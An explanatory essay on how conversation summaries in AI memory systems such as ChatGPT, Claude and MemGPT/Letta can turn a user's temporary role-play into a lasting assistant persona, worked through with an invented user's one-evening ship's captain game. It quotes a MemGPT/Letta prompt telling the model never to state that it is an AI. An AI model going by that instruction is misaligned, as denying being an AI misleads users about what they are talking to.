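# How summaries of past conversations change an AI assistant's persona between sessions

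## What an assistant carries from one conversation to the next

Many AI assistants keep a record of earlier conversations and give it to the language model when a new conversation begins. A model usually writes this record, which is usually far shorter than the conversations themselves. This saves users from having to explain their job, diet or half-finished project again. But the record can also change the assistant's persona, which is the character it presents through its tone, role, self-description and stance towards the user. For example, a user might ask for a role or tone for one evening, a model might record the request as a lasting fact, and the assistant might then act on it in later conversations. There seems to be no published study of this whole process, only of single steps in it.

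### The context window

A language model produces each reply from what it learned in training and the text in its context window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, defines the window as all the text a model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. The newer Claude models have room for a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Writing a reply does not alter the model, so it can use information from an earlier conversation only if that information is in the window again.

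This holds even within a single conversation. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers who build on the models behind ChatGPT, calls each request "independent and stateless". In its example, a knock-knock joke, the program must send "knock knock" and "Who's there?" along with "Orange" to get a sensible answer. OpenAI and Anthropic will both store the history on their own servers if developers prefer, but this only saves developers from resending it. OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the conversation as input.

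Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that developers can make up Claude's earlier turns in a request. Claude has no other record of the conversation to compare them with, so its past is in effect whatever text the context window holds.

A session is one conversation, from an empty context window to its end. If the product adds nothing at the start of the next session, the assistant has no access to the nicknames and rules it agreed on with the user in the last one.

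If everything the user and the assistant ever wrote is pasted into each new conversation, the history eventually outgrows the context window. Long before that, Anthropic warns, accuracy and recall get worse as the token count rises. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a mid-sized open model up to 100,000 tokens of chat history at once and asked it questions from LongMemEval-S, a benchmark on long conversation histories. It got 22.2% right. The same model got 78.0% right when the best search method first picked out ten relevant messages. A stronger model might lose less, but the result explains why products select what to bring back.

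### Original messages and derived text

A system can store past messages word for word and search them later, or it can store text that a model has made out of them. Zhou and colleagues call the stored messages "raw history" and the model's text "explicit memory", which includes summaries, extracted facts and linked notes. A plainer name for explicit memory is "derived text".

Original messages and derived text differ at the memory write, the step that determines what a system stores from a conversation and in what words. The system copies original messages, so there is little to decide, but a model producing derived text has to judge what mattered and phrase it. In a later session, the assistant may have only that phrasing to go on.

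Most systems store both records of conversations and information derived from them. MemoryBank, one of the six research systems that Zhou and colleagues tested, keeps conversation content together with summaries of it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a common process in which systems first log dialogue turns and user actions, then gradually turn these records into reusable facts. Some systems also keep provenance, a record of which messages each stored statement came from.

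Derived text is mostly about the user, but it can also be about the assistant. MemGPT, an early system, permanently keeps a short text about the assistant in the context window. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, has a category named "agent_identity" for what the user requires of the agent in the long term, separate from the user's profile. A role meant for one evening does not belong in that category, but it could end up there if whoever does the sorting misses the time limit.

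### How ChatGPT and Claude have stored past chats

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has settled on one form of storage, and both have changed course within the past year.

ChatGPT's memory began as short notes. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test that February, with examples such as a user's toddler who loves jellyfish, and OpenAI launched the feature in April. ChatGPT wrote these "saved memories" during the conversation, usually on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a second source, insights that ChatGPT gathers from all past chats without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a rebuilt version in June 2026, calls the method "dreaming" and describes it as a background process that goes through many conversations and composes a memory from them. Users can read and correct a summary of the result.

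OpenAI's main complaint about the older notes was that they became outdated. A user says "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight", flies home, and weeks later still gets restaurants in Singapore, because a temporary circumstance was stored as a lasting fact. With dreaming, a model rewrites the record, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Such rewriting could presumably also record that a role ChatGPT was playing has ended. But the evaluations OpenAI describes concern facts about the user, the user's preferences and the passage of time, and its examples do not include a role that ChatGPT once played. The preferences it wants ChatGPT to carry forward include instructions for how to respond, and a request to talk like somebody else looks very much like one of those instructions.

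According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the improved memory keeps updating a broad summary but can still draw on past chats, and some users can switch back to the old list of notes. A "Sources" panel under a reply may link to the chat behind a personal detail, though OpenAI cautions that the panel may not show everything that shaped the reply.

In August 2025 Anthropic let paying users ask Claude to search their past chats, a different approach from the profile that ChatGPT compiled. Willison (2025), in *Claude Memory*, reported the findings of Shlok Khemani, who had worked out the design from outside. Khemani found that each conversation began with a blank slate and that Claude searched only the raw history, with no summaries written by a model. Willison, a programmer who had objected to ChatGPT's profile, welcomed this because users could see each search as it happened.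 Claude was already becoming more like ChatGPT when his post appeared on 12 September. Team customers had received a memory summary the day before, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Individual subscribers began to get it on 23 October, and free users on 2 March 2026.

That summary synthesised the user's whole chat history outside projects. Claude refreshed it every 24 hours, and it supplied context for every new standalone conversation. On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced it with separate, categorised entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation, and since 25 August users have been able to edit or delete each entry. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, confirms the change and lists the daily summary only as a legacy version for Enterprise plans. For paying users, Claude can still search the original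 chats as well as use the new entries.

### Where a temporary persona comes from

Models act as helpful assistants by default because their developers train them to, but they will take on other characters when asked, which is the simplest way a different persona arises. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, wrote prompts for 275 roles, among them an editor, a jester and an oracle, and had another model grade the replies. In some replies, the model fully adopted the role and did not mention being an AI. In others, it showed traits of the role but still identified itself as an AI, and in the rest it did not take on the role.

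A persona can also shift when nobody has asked for a role. To measure this, Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of three open-weight models, which are the numbers a network computes internally as it produces text. They took the difference between the average activations for default replies and for replies fully in character, and called this direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default persona. They then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four kinds of subject, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed within their usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. Users pushed the models away from their default persona by disclosing emotional distress, pressing them to reflect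 on their own workings, or asking for writing in a particular voice.

Lu and colleagues also found that the content of the latest user message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but hardly predicted how far the reply would move from the previous one (R² of 0.10). They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the most recent message and much less on its earlier position, although each message also depends on the conversation so far. They did not test new sessions, but if they are right, a new session about a spreadsheet should start near the default unless stored text brings back the old manner.

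*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the finding about coding. The researchers copied a real coding session of 1,242 turns at a dozen points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that said it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length might say it liked Python after the real session. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower for assistant-like wording on a scale from 0 to 3, and the drop tended to appear early instead of building over time. The two results can both be right, because Lu and colleagues looked at activations while a model helped with code in short, simulated exchanges, whereas Ding and colleagues looked at wording when a personal question interrupted a long job. Coding may keep a model in its usual persona only while the conversation is about code.

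### Dana and the ship's captain

A small invented case makes the steps easier to keep apart. On Tuesday Dana writes to an assistant: "Just for tonight, play a gruff ship's captain and order me through my chores." Four turns of banter follow. Then Dana writes: "Game over, thanks." Before the next session, the system might have stored any of these:

- **Version A:** the transcript, with every message as Dana and the assistant wrote it.
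- **Version B:** "On Tuesday Dana asked for a captain role-play for one evening; it ended."
- **Version C:** "The assistant is Dana's gruff captain; they share a teasing bond."

A conversation often contains frames, which are words that show how to take the rest of it. Dana's are "just for tonight", "play" and "game over". Version A keeps them all. Version B drops the jokes, the chores and the captain's voice, but it keeps the frame by recording that Dana asked for a role-play, that it was for one evening, and that it is finished.

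Version C includes none of that. It turns something that happened on Tuesday into a description of what the assistant is. It also claims a "teasing bond" that appears in no message, which a model would have had to infer from four turns of joking. C is partly accurate, since Dana did have a gruff captain for an evening and the two did tease each other. Because B and C are both derived text and about equally short, the need for brevity alone cannot explain why a system would produce C.

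A product's design affects which of these is likely. Khemani's notes on ChatGPT describe a section of recent conversations that in 2025 included only the user's messages. For Dana's evening, that section would have kept the request and the "Game over" but dropped everything the captain said. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude now adds to memory as the user chats, "instead of summarizing conversations after they end". An entry written during the banter could take account of "just for tonight" but not of an ending Dana hasn't typed yet, and it would stay out of date until a later update corrected it.

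Deleting the chat would not necessarily help Dana, who could erase version A and still have version C. Under Claude's old daily summary, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary. Now, according to Anthropic, memory entries that came from a conversation remain after the user deletes it, until the user removes them too.

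## When a summary changes a persona instead of recording it

Version C of Dana's evening, in which the assistant simply "is Dana's gruff captain", could turn a game into part of the assistant's persona. Re-authoring is a convenient name for this change. It has happened when three conditions hold:

1. The original role or tone had a limit in time or purpose.
2. The stored text presents the role or tone without that limit.
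3. In a later session, the assistant behaves accordingly.

The word comes from narrative therapy, where Michael White and David Epston used it for helping people retell their lives to include events left out of stories about their problems. A person in therapy takes part in the retelling and can reject it, but a model may rewrite an assistant's role without anyone intending or noticing the change.

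A user can limit a persona to a period, by saying "just for tonight", or to a purpose, as when a student asks for a strict examiner's tone while the assistant marks one essay. If a system stores "The assistant is a strict examiner" but never uses that line in a later session, the record is wrong because it omits the limit, but the persona hasn't changed. Even if the system does use the line, a stern reply is weak evidence that the line caused it, because the student's new message may have invited it. Because replies vary, a test would need to run the later session many times with the line and many times without it, then compare the assistant's tone, role, self-description and stance.

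*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) includes a similar requirement among its proposed criteria for whether an AI system remains the same interlocutor over time. Under this criterion, the system should make any change of role explicit, specify its scope and duration, and track whether it is temporary or persistent. The framework is conceptual, so it gives no figures for how often assistants fail to do this.

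### Temporary states and lasting traits

In 1977 the linguist Greg Carlson drew a distinction that fits version C well. *A Minimalist Analysis of Stage Level and Individual Level Predicates* explains it with examples. "John was drunk" is true if one of John's stages, roughly a slice of his life, was a stage of being drunk. "John was intelligent" attributes a permanent characteristic to John as an individual. Linguists therefore call "drunk" a stage-level predicate and "intelligent" an individual-level one. "Is tired" is also stage-level, and "is gruff", on its most natural reading, is individual-level.

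According to eCampusOntario's *Chapter 7*, part of an online linguistics textbook, people who hear that Ash is tall infer that Ash will stay tall unless someone tells them otherwise. If they hear that Ash is bored, they don't assume that the boredom will last. Likewise, a reader who finds "The assistant is Dana's gruff captain" in memory on Thursday will tend to assume that it still holds, but wouldn't get that impression from "The assistant was being gruff on Tuesday."

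Putting version C into the past tense would not be enough, because "The assistant was gruff" can still suggest that gruffness used to be the assistant's character, just as "John was intelligent" describes a lasting characteristic that John used to have. The past tense is enough for OpenAI's example of the Singapore trip because a trip ends.

The distinction between temporary and lasting states is not sharp. Phrases with "when" sound natural with temporary states, as in "when Ash is bored", and odd with lasting ones, as in "when Ash is tall". But "when the assistant is Dana's captain" sounds fine, because people take on roles and leave them. Fernald (1999) found that the distinction's effects vary across the contexts where it is supposed to matter, and argued that linguists' analyses differ because they start from different examples. To judge a summary, it is enough to consider whether someone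 who had only the stored sentence would expect it to be true next week.

### Leaving out "in the game"

Philosophers have encountered a related problem in sentences about fiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" seems at best true in a work of fiction, while "Many readers pity Anna Karenina" seems true outright. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed treating some sentences about fiction as having a prefix, "In such-and-such fiction, ...", which a speaker can say or leave unsaid.

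Lewis analysed the prefix in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "In the fiction *f*, *A*" means that, of the worlds where someone tells *f* as known fact, *A* is true in those most like ours. (In another version, Lewis compares them with the world as the community that produced the story believed it to be.) For Dana, *f* is Tuesday's exchange. In the worlds most like ours where those messages are told as known fact, a gruff captain really is giving orders, so "In Tuesday's game, the assistant was a gruff captain" is true.

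In a passage that García-Carpintero quotes in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, Lewis states that our own world is not one of these, because anything told here as fiction is not told here as known fact. Deleting the prefix from a true sentence of the form "In *f*, *A*" may therefore leave a true sentence or a false one. "Dana has dishes to wash" was true both in the game and in real life, but "The assistant is a ship's captain" was true only in the game. A model that removes every prefix will get some of the evening right, which makes its mistakes harder to spot.

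This also explains how version C could include a "teasing bond". Readers take more to be true in a story than its text states, such as that Holmes has two nostrils, to use García-Carpintero's example. A captain and a sailor who tease each other for four turns presumably get on, so a model could reasonably infer a bond between the characters. If it then drops the prefix, the summary presents the bond as a fact about Dana and the assistant.

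In conversation people often leave the prefix out, which does no harm as long as everyone can supply it. *Telling the Tale*, a philosophy paper that Cambridge University Press put online in 2020, contrasts two people who are asked whether Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street. The one taking a general knowledge test is right to answer "true", while the one talking to a naive tourist near the Underground station is right to answer that Holmes was a fictional character. An assistant reading version C is in much the same position as the tourist, because the line sits among true statements about Dana's job and diet, and nothing around it suggests a game.

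A capable model might restore the prefix itself, since chat assistants don't command ships. More realistic roles are easier to mistake for fact. "The assistant is Dana's blunt old friend", for example, could be a plain description of how the two of them talk.

Lewis's prefix doesn't help with tone, though, because nobody is pretending. If Dana asks for blunt answers tonight, the assistant really is blunt tonight. A summary that leaves out "tonight" turns a temporary state into a trait, so Carlson's distinction applies here too.

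### How people mark play

The sociologist Erving Goffman studied how people signal that they are not in earnest. Davis (1975), in *Review Symposium*, sets out the main terms of Goffman's book *Frame Analysis* (1974). In "keying", people model something on an activity that already has a meaning, but all see the new version as "something quite else". Play-fights, rehearsals and films are examples. Brackets in time and space show where the keyed activity starts and stops, and they are usually clear in a theatre. In Dana's evening, "just for tonight" and "Game over" are clear brackets too. Goffman uses "frame" to mean the whole understanding of a situation that such phrases help people to share.

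People can describe a keyed activity from inside or outside it. Persson's *Goffman style* gives two of Goffman's examples about otters, in which someone absorbed in the scene reports that the little otter is about to attack his mother, and someone standing back from it reports that the otters "are not really fighting". Version C describes Dana's evening from inside the game, and version B describes it from outside.

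Goffman distinguished keying, where everyone knows what is going on, from fabrication, where some people deliberately give others a false idea of it. On Tuesday both Dana and the assistant could see the word "play". By Thursday the assistant may have only version C, but nobody has tried to deceive it, so this is closer to what Goffman called downkeying, in which a keyed activity turns into the thing it was modelled on. Davis mentions a person who thinks a bank is being robbed when a crew is filming a robbery. That person could look for the cameras, but an assistant with no access to the original messages can't check them for signs of a game that Dana still remembers.

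### From an act to a trait

There are intermediate steps between "gave orders on Tuesday" and "is gruff." Semin and Fiedler (1988), in *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons*, arranged the words people use about each other on a four-level scale from concrete to abstract. The sentences about Dana's evening are not from their paper.

| Kind of word | What it describes | Dana's evening |
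|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | One particular activity, always with some physical feature in common | "The assistant wrote Dana a list of orders." |
| Interpretive action verb | A broad class of behaviour, with some interpretation | "The assistant teased Dana." |
| State verb | A feeling or mental state with no clear beginning or end | "The assistant likes Dana." |
| Adjective | A quality of the person | "The assistant is gruff." |

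Semin and Fiedler expected more abstract words to imply a more lasting quality and to reveal more about the person but less about the situation. They also expected statements with such words to be harder to verify and easier to dispute. In their first two studies, they found that each of these properties varied systematically with the kind of word.

The researchers left nouns out of the studies, but noted that a noun can work like an adjective when it is the main point of the sentence, as in "The young man is the thief". By that rule, both "gruff" and "captain" in "is Dana's gruff captain" are at the abstract end of the scale. "Teasing bond" is also abstract, because it turns "teased", which reports something that happened on Tuesday, into a description of the relationship.

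Abstract wording is often right. "Dana is vegetarian" is better to store than a list of dinners. But an abstract description is hard to correct when it's wrong. Anyone with the transcript can check in seconds whether the assistant wrote a list of orders, while no single message can confirm that the assistant is gruff, and one polite message wouldn't refute it, since gruff people are sometimes polite. Semin and Fiedler studied how people interpret language, and a language model may not draw the same inferences from an adjective.

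### Changes that look similar

Forgetting is nearly the opposite problem. In one of Natangelo's examples, a user mentions a food allergy in session 1 and the assistant doesn't account for it when planning meals in session 5. If a system forgot Dana's whole evening, the assistant would go back to its usual manner. Re-authoring happens only when the summary keeps the role but drops its limit.

Invented memories are a separate case because the event never took place. Natangelo compares some failures of AI assistants to Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder in which patients may unknowingly fill gaps with plausible but inaccurate stories. "Dana asked the captain to stay for good" would be an invention of this kind. The bond in Version C is a small invention, but Version C would still be a re-authored account without it, even though every remaining word would have some basis in what happened.

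A persona can also drift within one session, as Lu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both observed. Natangelo describes an assistant that says it offers medical information, not diagnoses, and later tells a user with a burning sensation to start a course of antibiotics. Stored text plays no part in that change. Another of Natangelo's examples is harder to distinguish from re-authoring because the change happens across sessions. The assistant is a neutral research assistant in session 1, a motivational coach in session 3 and a supportive friend in session 5. But by then the user was talking about career problems and stress, which could have caused the new tone on their own. The change would count as re-authoring only if a stored description had caused it.

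Drift can also enter a summary. For example, an assistant might slide into a mystical tone one evening, and a model might record "The assistant is a mystical guide". The definition doesn't strictly apply here, because nobody asked for the tone and so nobody set a limit on it. It would still be a poor summary, and the fix would be to record what happened and when.

A lasting preference that the system has learned correctly is the hardest case to tell apart from re-authoring. If Dana had written "From now on, be gruff with me", the memory "Dana wants gruff replies" would be accurate. After "just for tonight", the same memory would be wrong, although the assistant's replies the next day might be identical. The stored text and the later behaviour are not enough to identify re-authoring, so someone has to check the original messages. This is one reason to keep provenance.

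### Hard cases

Suppose Dana asks for the captain every night in November and ends the game each time. The thirty requests show a habit, which is a lasting fact about Dana, but they don't amount to a request for the captain at all times. A true summary would be "In November Dana asked for the captain game every evening and ended it each time." With that in its context, the assistant could sensibly offer the game after dinner, but it would have no reason to answer a tax question in the captain's voice at nine in the morning. If it did so because the stored line had become "The assistant is Dana's captain", that would be re-authoring.

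This case is less clear if Dana gradually stops typing "just for tonight" and "Game over". Dana may now take the limits for granted or may no longer want any. A summary can record that the phrases stopped without giving a reason, and the assistant can ask Dana why.

A user may keep using a nickname after the game it came from has ended. Suppose the assistant, playing the captain, calls Dana "Barnacle", and on Friday Dana signs a message about a spreadsheet with that name. Dana now uses the nickname outside the game, so it is right to store it as current: "Dana got the nickname Barnacle in the captain game and now uses it elsewhere." The captain's gruff voice did not carry over, and a summary that brought the captain back because of the nickname would be rewriting the role. The evidence that the nickname is current would also be much weaker if only the assistant had kept using it and Dana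 had merely not objected.

Some requests for a tone have no stated end date. Suppose Dana writes, "Be blunter with me," while the assistant is editing a cover letter. If Dana meant this as a general rule, a memory that presents it as one is accurate. But Dana may have meant it only for this letter, or for all editing, and probably didn't mean it to apply to advice about a bereavement. An accurate summary would include the occasion: "Dana asked for blunter comments while the assistant was editing a cover letter, and gave no end date." We can't tell whether a broader version meets the definition of re-authoring without knowing what Dana meant.

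People also say sincere things in the middle of a game. "Aye, Captain, but my back really is bad, so no lifting" contains a fact that a later session may need, and a summary that put "in the game" before everything would obscure it. Goffman's scheme, as Davis describes it, separates the main story line of an activity from other lines that run alongside it, out of frame. An accurate summary would make the same separation: "Dana and the assistant played a captain game, which is over. During it Dana mentioned a bad back, apparently in earnest."

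"I'd be lost without you, Captain" is harder to interpret, because Dana could be speaking as the sailor, making a real admission, or doing a bit of both. The safest summary would quote the line and note that Dana said it during the game. Writing "Dana depends on the assistant" would treat the line as a real admission without evidence, and could lead the assistant to be protective or over-familiar in later sessions.

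### How one evening could become permanent

None of this establishes that re-authoring happens, or that its effects would last if it did. The argument that a temporary role could become permanent has three premises:

1. Writing a summary tends to drop the frame.
2. In a later session, the assistant acts on the unframed statement.
3. What the assistant does there becomes material for the next summary.

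Therefore a passing role can become a standing one.

The argument needs premise 3 because otherwise the captain might reappear once and vanish when a model next rewrote the memory. On Thursday nobody types "just for tonight", so if the assistant greets Dana gruffly and Dana plays along, the transcript contains a gruff assistant and no limit on the role. A careful model could then accurately summarize Thursday as "The assistant speaks gruffly to Dana". Once one summary leaves out the "just for tonight" limit, even accurate later summaries can keep the role going.

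Each premise faces a serious objection. Against premise 1, version B is about as short as version C, so the frame may be lost because of particular models or instructions rather than summarising itself. Against premise 2, the assistant also uses its training and the user's latest message, and a single stored line may not outweigh a question about a spreadsheet. Against premise 3, Dana can type "Why are you talking like that?", and this complaint will also be part of what the next summary is drawn from.

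The conclusion is only that a temporary role *can* become permanent, so the premises don't have to hold every time. Suppose, for illustration, that each temporary role independently had a one-in-fifty chance of becoming permanent. A user who tried fifty roles would then have a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of ending up with at least one permanent role. The chance would be lower for users who notice and correct such entries in the summary.

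One could also object that an assistant has no fixed persona for a summary to alter. Natangelo stresses that language models keep no persistent state between calls, and Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest message. Perhaps the model creates the assistant's character anew each time. Goffman took a similar view of people. In a passage Davis quotes, he describes the self as "a changeable formula for managing oneself" during events, not something half hidden behind them.

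But the definition of re-authoring requires only a change in behaviour. If the same model answers the same message gruffly with version C in its context and neutrally without it, then version C has changed how the assistant presents itself, whether or not the assistant has a fixed character. Re-authoring may even be more plausible if it has none, because there is then less to counteract a stored description of one.

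A consistent persona wouldn't show that the summaries were accurate, either. An assistant that greeted Dana as the captain in every session for a year could satisfy Natangelo's demand for a role that continues across sessions and still fail the demand to keep track of which role changes were temporary.

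## How MemGPT-style systems write about the user and themselves

A passing role becomes permanent only if the system records it as a lasting fact. This could happen in MemGPT, which lets an assistant edit its own description. *MemGPT* (Packer, Fang and colleagues, 2023) takes its design from operating systems, which make a computer seem to have more memory than it has by moving data between fast memory and disk. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory and external databases serve as the disk. The language model makes many of the decisions about what to save and look up.

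Context windows were small in 2023. Packer and colleagues estimated that, after 1,000 tokens of instructions, a 4,000-token window had room for about 60 messages and GPT-4's 8,000-token window had room for about 140. By the same arithmetic, a million-token window would hold about 20,000, so an ordinary chat can now go on much longer before older messages have to be removed.

### The parts of the system

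MemGPT divides the context window into three parts:

- The system instructions explain to the model how its memory works and which functions it can call. They never change.
- The working context is a short text that the model can edit. It holds key facts about the user and about the persona the agent has adopted.
- The message queue holds recent messages and other events in order. Its first entry is a summary of messages that have already left the queue.

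Recall storage and archival storage are both outside the context window. Recall storage keeps the whole history of messages and events word for word. Archival storage holds whatever else the model decides to save, which can include the agent's own facts and experiences. Text from either store reaches the model only when it calls a search function, by writing a command for the surrounding program to run.

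MemGPT has no sessions in the usual sense. Packer and colleagues wanted an agent that could carry on "without boundary or reset", so Dana's Tuesday and Thursday conversations would be in the same queue. If Dana wrote little in between, the model could still read Tuesday's "Game over" on Thursday. The important break comes later, when Tuesday's messages leave the context window and a summary replaces them, a process programmers call compaction.

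### What happens when the queue fills

A revised version of the paper gives the order of events. The percentages are examples, and a developer could choose others.

1. When the text in the window passes 70% of the limit, the program adds a "memory pressure" warning to the queue. The model can then save anything important to the working context or archival storage.
2. When the text passes 100%, the program removes the oldest messages, about 50% of the window's worth.
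3. A model writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages, and the program puts it at the front of the queue.
4. The removed messages stay in recall storage indefinitely.

With an 8,000-token window, the warning would come at 5,600 tokens. The program would later remove about 4,000 tokens, or 80 messages if each is about 50 tokens long, as Packer and colleagues assumed.

Each of these recursive summaries is made partly from the previous one. The model summarizes a message's original words only once, and after that it works from the summary. Each new summary can drop more details, and later ones can't restore them unless the model looks up the original messages. Packer and colleagues call the method "inherently lossy" and expect it to leave large holes in an agent's memory over time, so they also keep the original messages.

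The warning can also prompt the model to generalise. In one of the paper's illustrations, the agent asks what draws a user to Formula 1 and sailing, and the user answers "speed of course, the thrill and the adrenaline". When the program then warns that it will soon trim the conversation, the model saves a line that begins "Key Personality Trait" and describes a taste for adrenaline-rush activities such as Formula 1 and intense gaming sessions, but doesn't mention sailing. This may be a fair reading of the user, and a single illustration doesn't show how often models write like this. But the same move from an event to a trait produces version C of Dana's evening, and here the designers present it as the system working well.

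### The persona block

The model edits its working context with two functions, one that appends text and one that replaces it. *AUGUSTUS* (Jain, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) lists both for a system that reuses much of MemGPT's design. The model chooses a section, "persona" or "human", and supplies the new text. To replace text, it must also give the old text exactly, and it can delete a line by replacing it with nothing. In older documentation from Letta, the company that grew out of MemGPT, the code for the replace function is an ordinary find-and-replace.

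Neither function has a field for a date, an expiry or the message that prompted the edit. A model can write "for tonight only" into the text, but the program doesn't require it to.

The model can always see the "persona" section, or persona block. PromptHub's *System instructions example for Letta (formerly MemGPT)* reproduces the prompt, which explains that the block "stores details about your current persona, guiding how you behave and respond". The prompt also instructs the model never to state that it is an AI and to immerse itself entirely in its persona, adding, "You are your persona." Jain and colleagues print a prompt with the same wording.

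A sentence in the persona block therefore has the force of an instruction, whatever it was when somebody first said it. "The assistant is Dana's gruff captain" would be a harmless line in a diary. In the persona block, it tells the model how to talk to Dana about everything. Letta makes the same comparison in its older documentation: editable memory can define an agent's behaviour just as a system prompt does, except that it can change over time. (A system prompt is the standing text in which a developer tells a model how to behave.)

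The word "current" in the prompt allows for a temporary persona. The model could properly write "Playing a gruff ship's captain for Dana tonight" in the block during the game, as long as it deleted the line afterwards.

Packer and colleagues show such a correction in another illustration. The agent greets a returning user by suggesting a chat about horror movies, and the user replies that they prefer romantic comedies. The agent then replaces "I watch horror movies." with "I like romantic comedies." and apologises. The user could correct the stored fact because the agent mentioned it. A stored tone is less visible. Dana would notice a curt reply on Thursday, but might attribute it to the model or the question.

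### Dana's evening in MemGPT

MemGPT could lose the words that frame Dana's game, "just for tonight" or "Game over", at three points. The sentences in this table are invented.

| What the model writes | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The edit to the persona block | "I am Dana's gruff captain." | "Captain game, tonight only" (deleted after "Game over") |
| The first summary of the queue | "Dana likes the assistant to be a gruff captain." | "Dana asked for a captain game for one evening, then ended it." |
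| The summary of that summary | "The assistant acts as Dana's captain." | "Dana once played a one-evening captain game." |

The model might first edit the persona block in the middle of the game. The prompt presents the block as a way to keep the persona consistent and encourages the model to reflect on its "personal growth" as it talks to the user, so the model has some reason to add the captain to it. When Dana ends the game, the model has to remember to delete that line.

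The first summary comes when Tuesday's messages are among the oldest in a full queue. They might be ten messages out of eighty, with the rest about recipes and taxes. The program removes messages by age and amount, so it could remove only the first part of the game. The first summary would then cover Dana's request but not the end of the game. The model would start the second summary from a sentence about a captain and the message "Game over, thanks", and would have to work out that they belong together.

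Tuesday's messages have normally left the context window by the time the second summary is written, so a limit that the first summary left out is unlikely to reappear. But the second summary might also leave out the captain altogether, and the role would then end unless the persona block still mentioned it.

A mistake in the persona block is more serious, because the block stays in the window and doesn't pass through the queue's summaries. Suppose the block still contains "I am Dana's gruff captain", while the summary accurately records that Dana ended the game. The model can see the contradiction and might fix it. Some weeks later, a new summary leaves out the game because a finished game no longer matters much. Nothing in the window now contradicts the block, so the captain persona stays.

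The system can also preserve the fact that the role-play was a game. The model might leave the persona block alone on Tuesday, or add a line marked "tonight only" and delete it at "Game over". The first summary could then record a one-evening game that ended, and the second could keep that record or omit the game entirely. On Thursday the model would give a plain answer to a question about a spreadsheet. MemGPT's existing functions allow all of this, so the outcome depends on what the model writes with them.

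Packer and colleagues did not measure which outcome is more common. They took their chats from a dataset in which people had agreed to play one consistent persona through all the sessions. Carrying a persona forward is always correct on such data, so the test could not show whether an agent fails to drop a persona when it should.

### Why the agent may not look up the original words

MemGPT offers a remedy for all three losses. Recall storage still contains every word Dana typed, so the agent can recover the frame if it searches there.

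The search would probably work, too. Jain and colleagues describe one of their search functions as case-insensitive, so a search for "captain" would find Dana's first message, which also contains "just for tonight". It would miss "Game over, thanks", which doesn't contain the word, but a search by date would return all the messages from that evening. Packer and colleagues also let the model search by similarity of meaning.

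But the agent needs a reason to search, and nothing in "I am Dana's gruff captain" suggests that a qualification is missing. The instructions may also discourage a search. In the prompt that Jain and colleagues print, searching the conversation history is "only necessary when a previous conversation is being referred to", and Dana's spreadsheet question doesn't refer to one. If Dana asked "Why are you talking like that?", the agent would have a much better reason to search.

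Packer and colleagues found support for this when they had MemGPT write the first message of a new session with and without its working context and recall storage. Removing recall storage, which holds the old conversations, made almost no difference, because the agent generally did not search it before greeting the user. Removing the working context made the greetings noticeably worse. In one sample greeting, the agent mentions its job as a tour guide at the local museum, presumably a detail of its assigned persona. The agent therefore relied on the short description in its working context at the start of a session. Newer models may search more readily, and the personas in this experiment were meant to persist between sessions.

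Users may have to ask for the search. In *How can I recover the complete message?*, a thread on Letta's forum, a user who had chatted with an agent for a long time could get only summarised information from it. Someone replied that messages must leave the context window to make room for new ones, and suggested asking the agent to search its past conversations. Dana could do the same, but would first have to suspect that the summary was wrong.

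### Memory blocks and background rewriting at Letta

Letta still offers the MemGPT architecture for chat applications, according to its *Agent memory & architecture*. Letta has generalised the two sections of working context into "memory blocks", which developers can add for any subject. Letta's *Memory Blocks* describes the original persona block as containing the agent's "self-concept, personality traits, and behavioral guidelines". The agent can edit this block, so it can change its rules of conduct as well as its description of itself.

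Letta has also added a second agent that reorganises memory while the main one is idle. *Memory Blocks and Sleep-Time Compute (Letta)*, a third-party course, calls it a "sleep-time agent". It could help Dana, because an agent that reads Tuesday's conversation afterwards can see both "just for tonight" and "Game over", but this depends on its instructions. In *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, another thread on Letta's forum, a user complains that the default instructions produce lazy background agents. One set of instructions in the thread, written for one user's setup, tells the agent to be "extremely aggressive with memory management", to record anything the user or main agent discussed or reacted to, and not to leave all its updates until the end of a session. An agent that followed these instructions would almost certainly record the captain, possibly before the game ended.

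Developers can also make a block read-only. In *How does memory work in Letta?*, Letta's forum agent, Ezra, lists its main persona block as read-only and set by a person called Cameron. Later in the thread, a user objects to one of Ezra's verbal habits, and Ezra replies that it is updating its persona block. The thread doesn't show the block before or after, and an agent's account of its own memory is not good evidence of an edit unless it is checked against the stored text.

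Other developers have adopted parts of the same design. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has a memory prompt that tells a model to update its memory when the user describes the model's role or how it should behave, such as "you are a web researcher". A request to "play a gruff ship's captain just for tonight" also fits that description, and only the words "just for tonight" distinguish it from a standing role.

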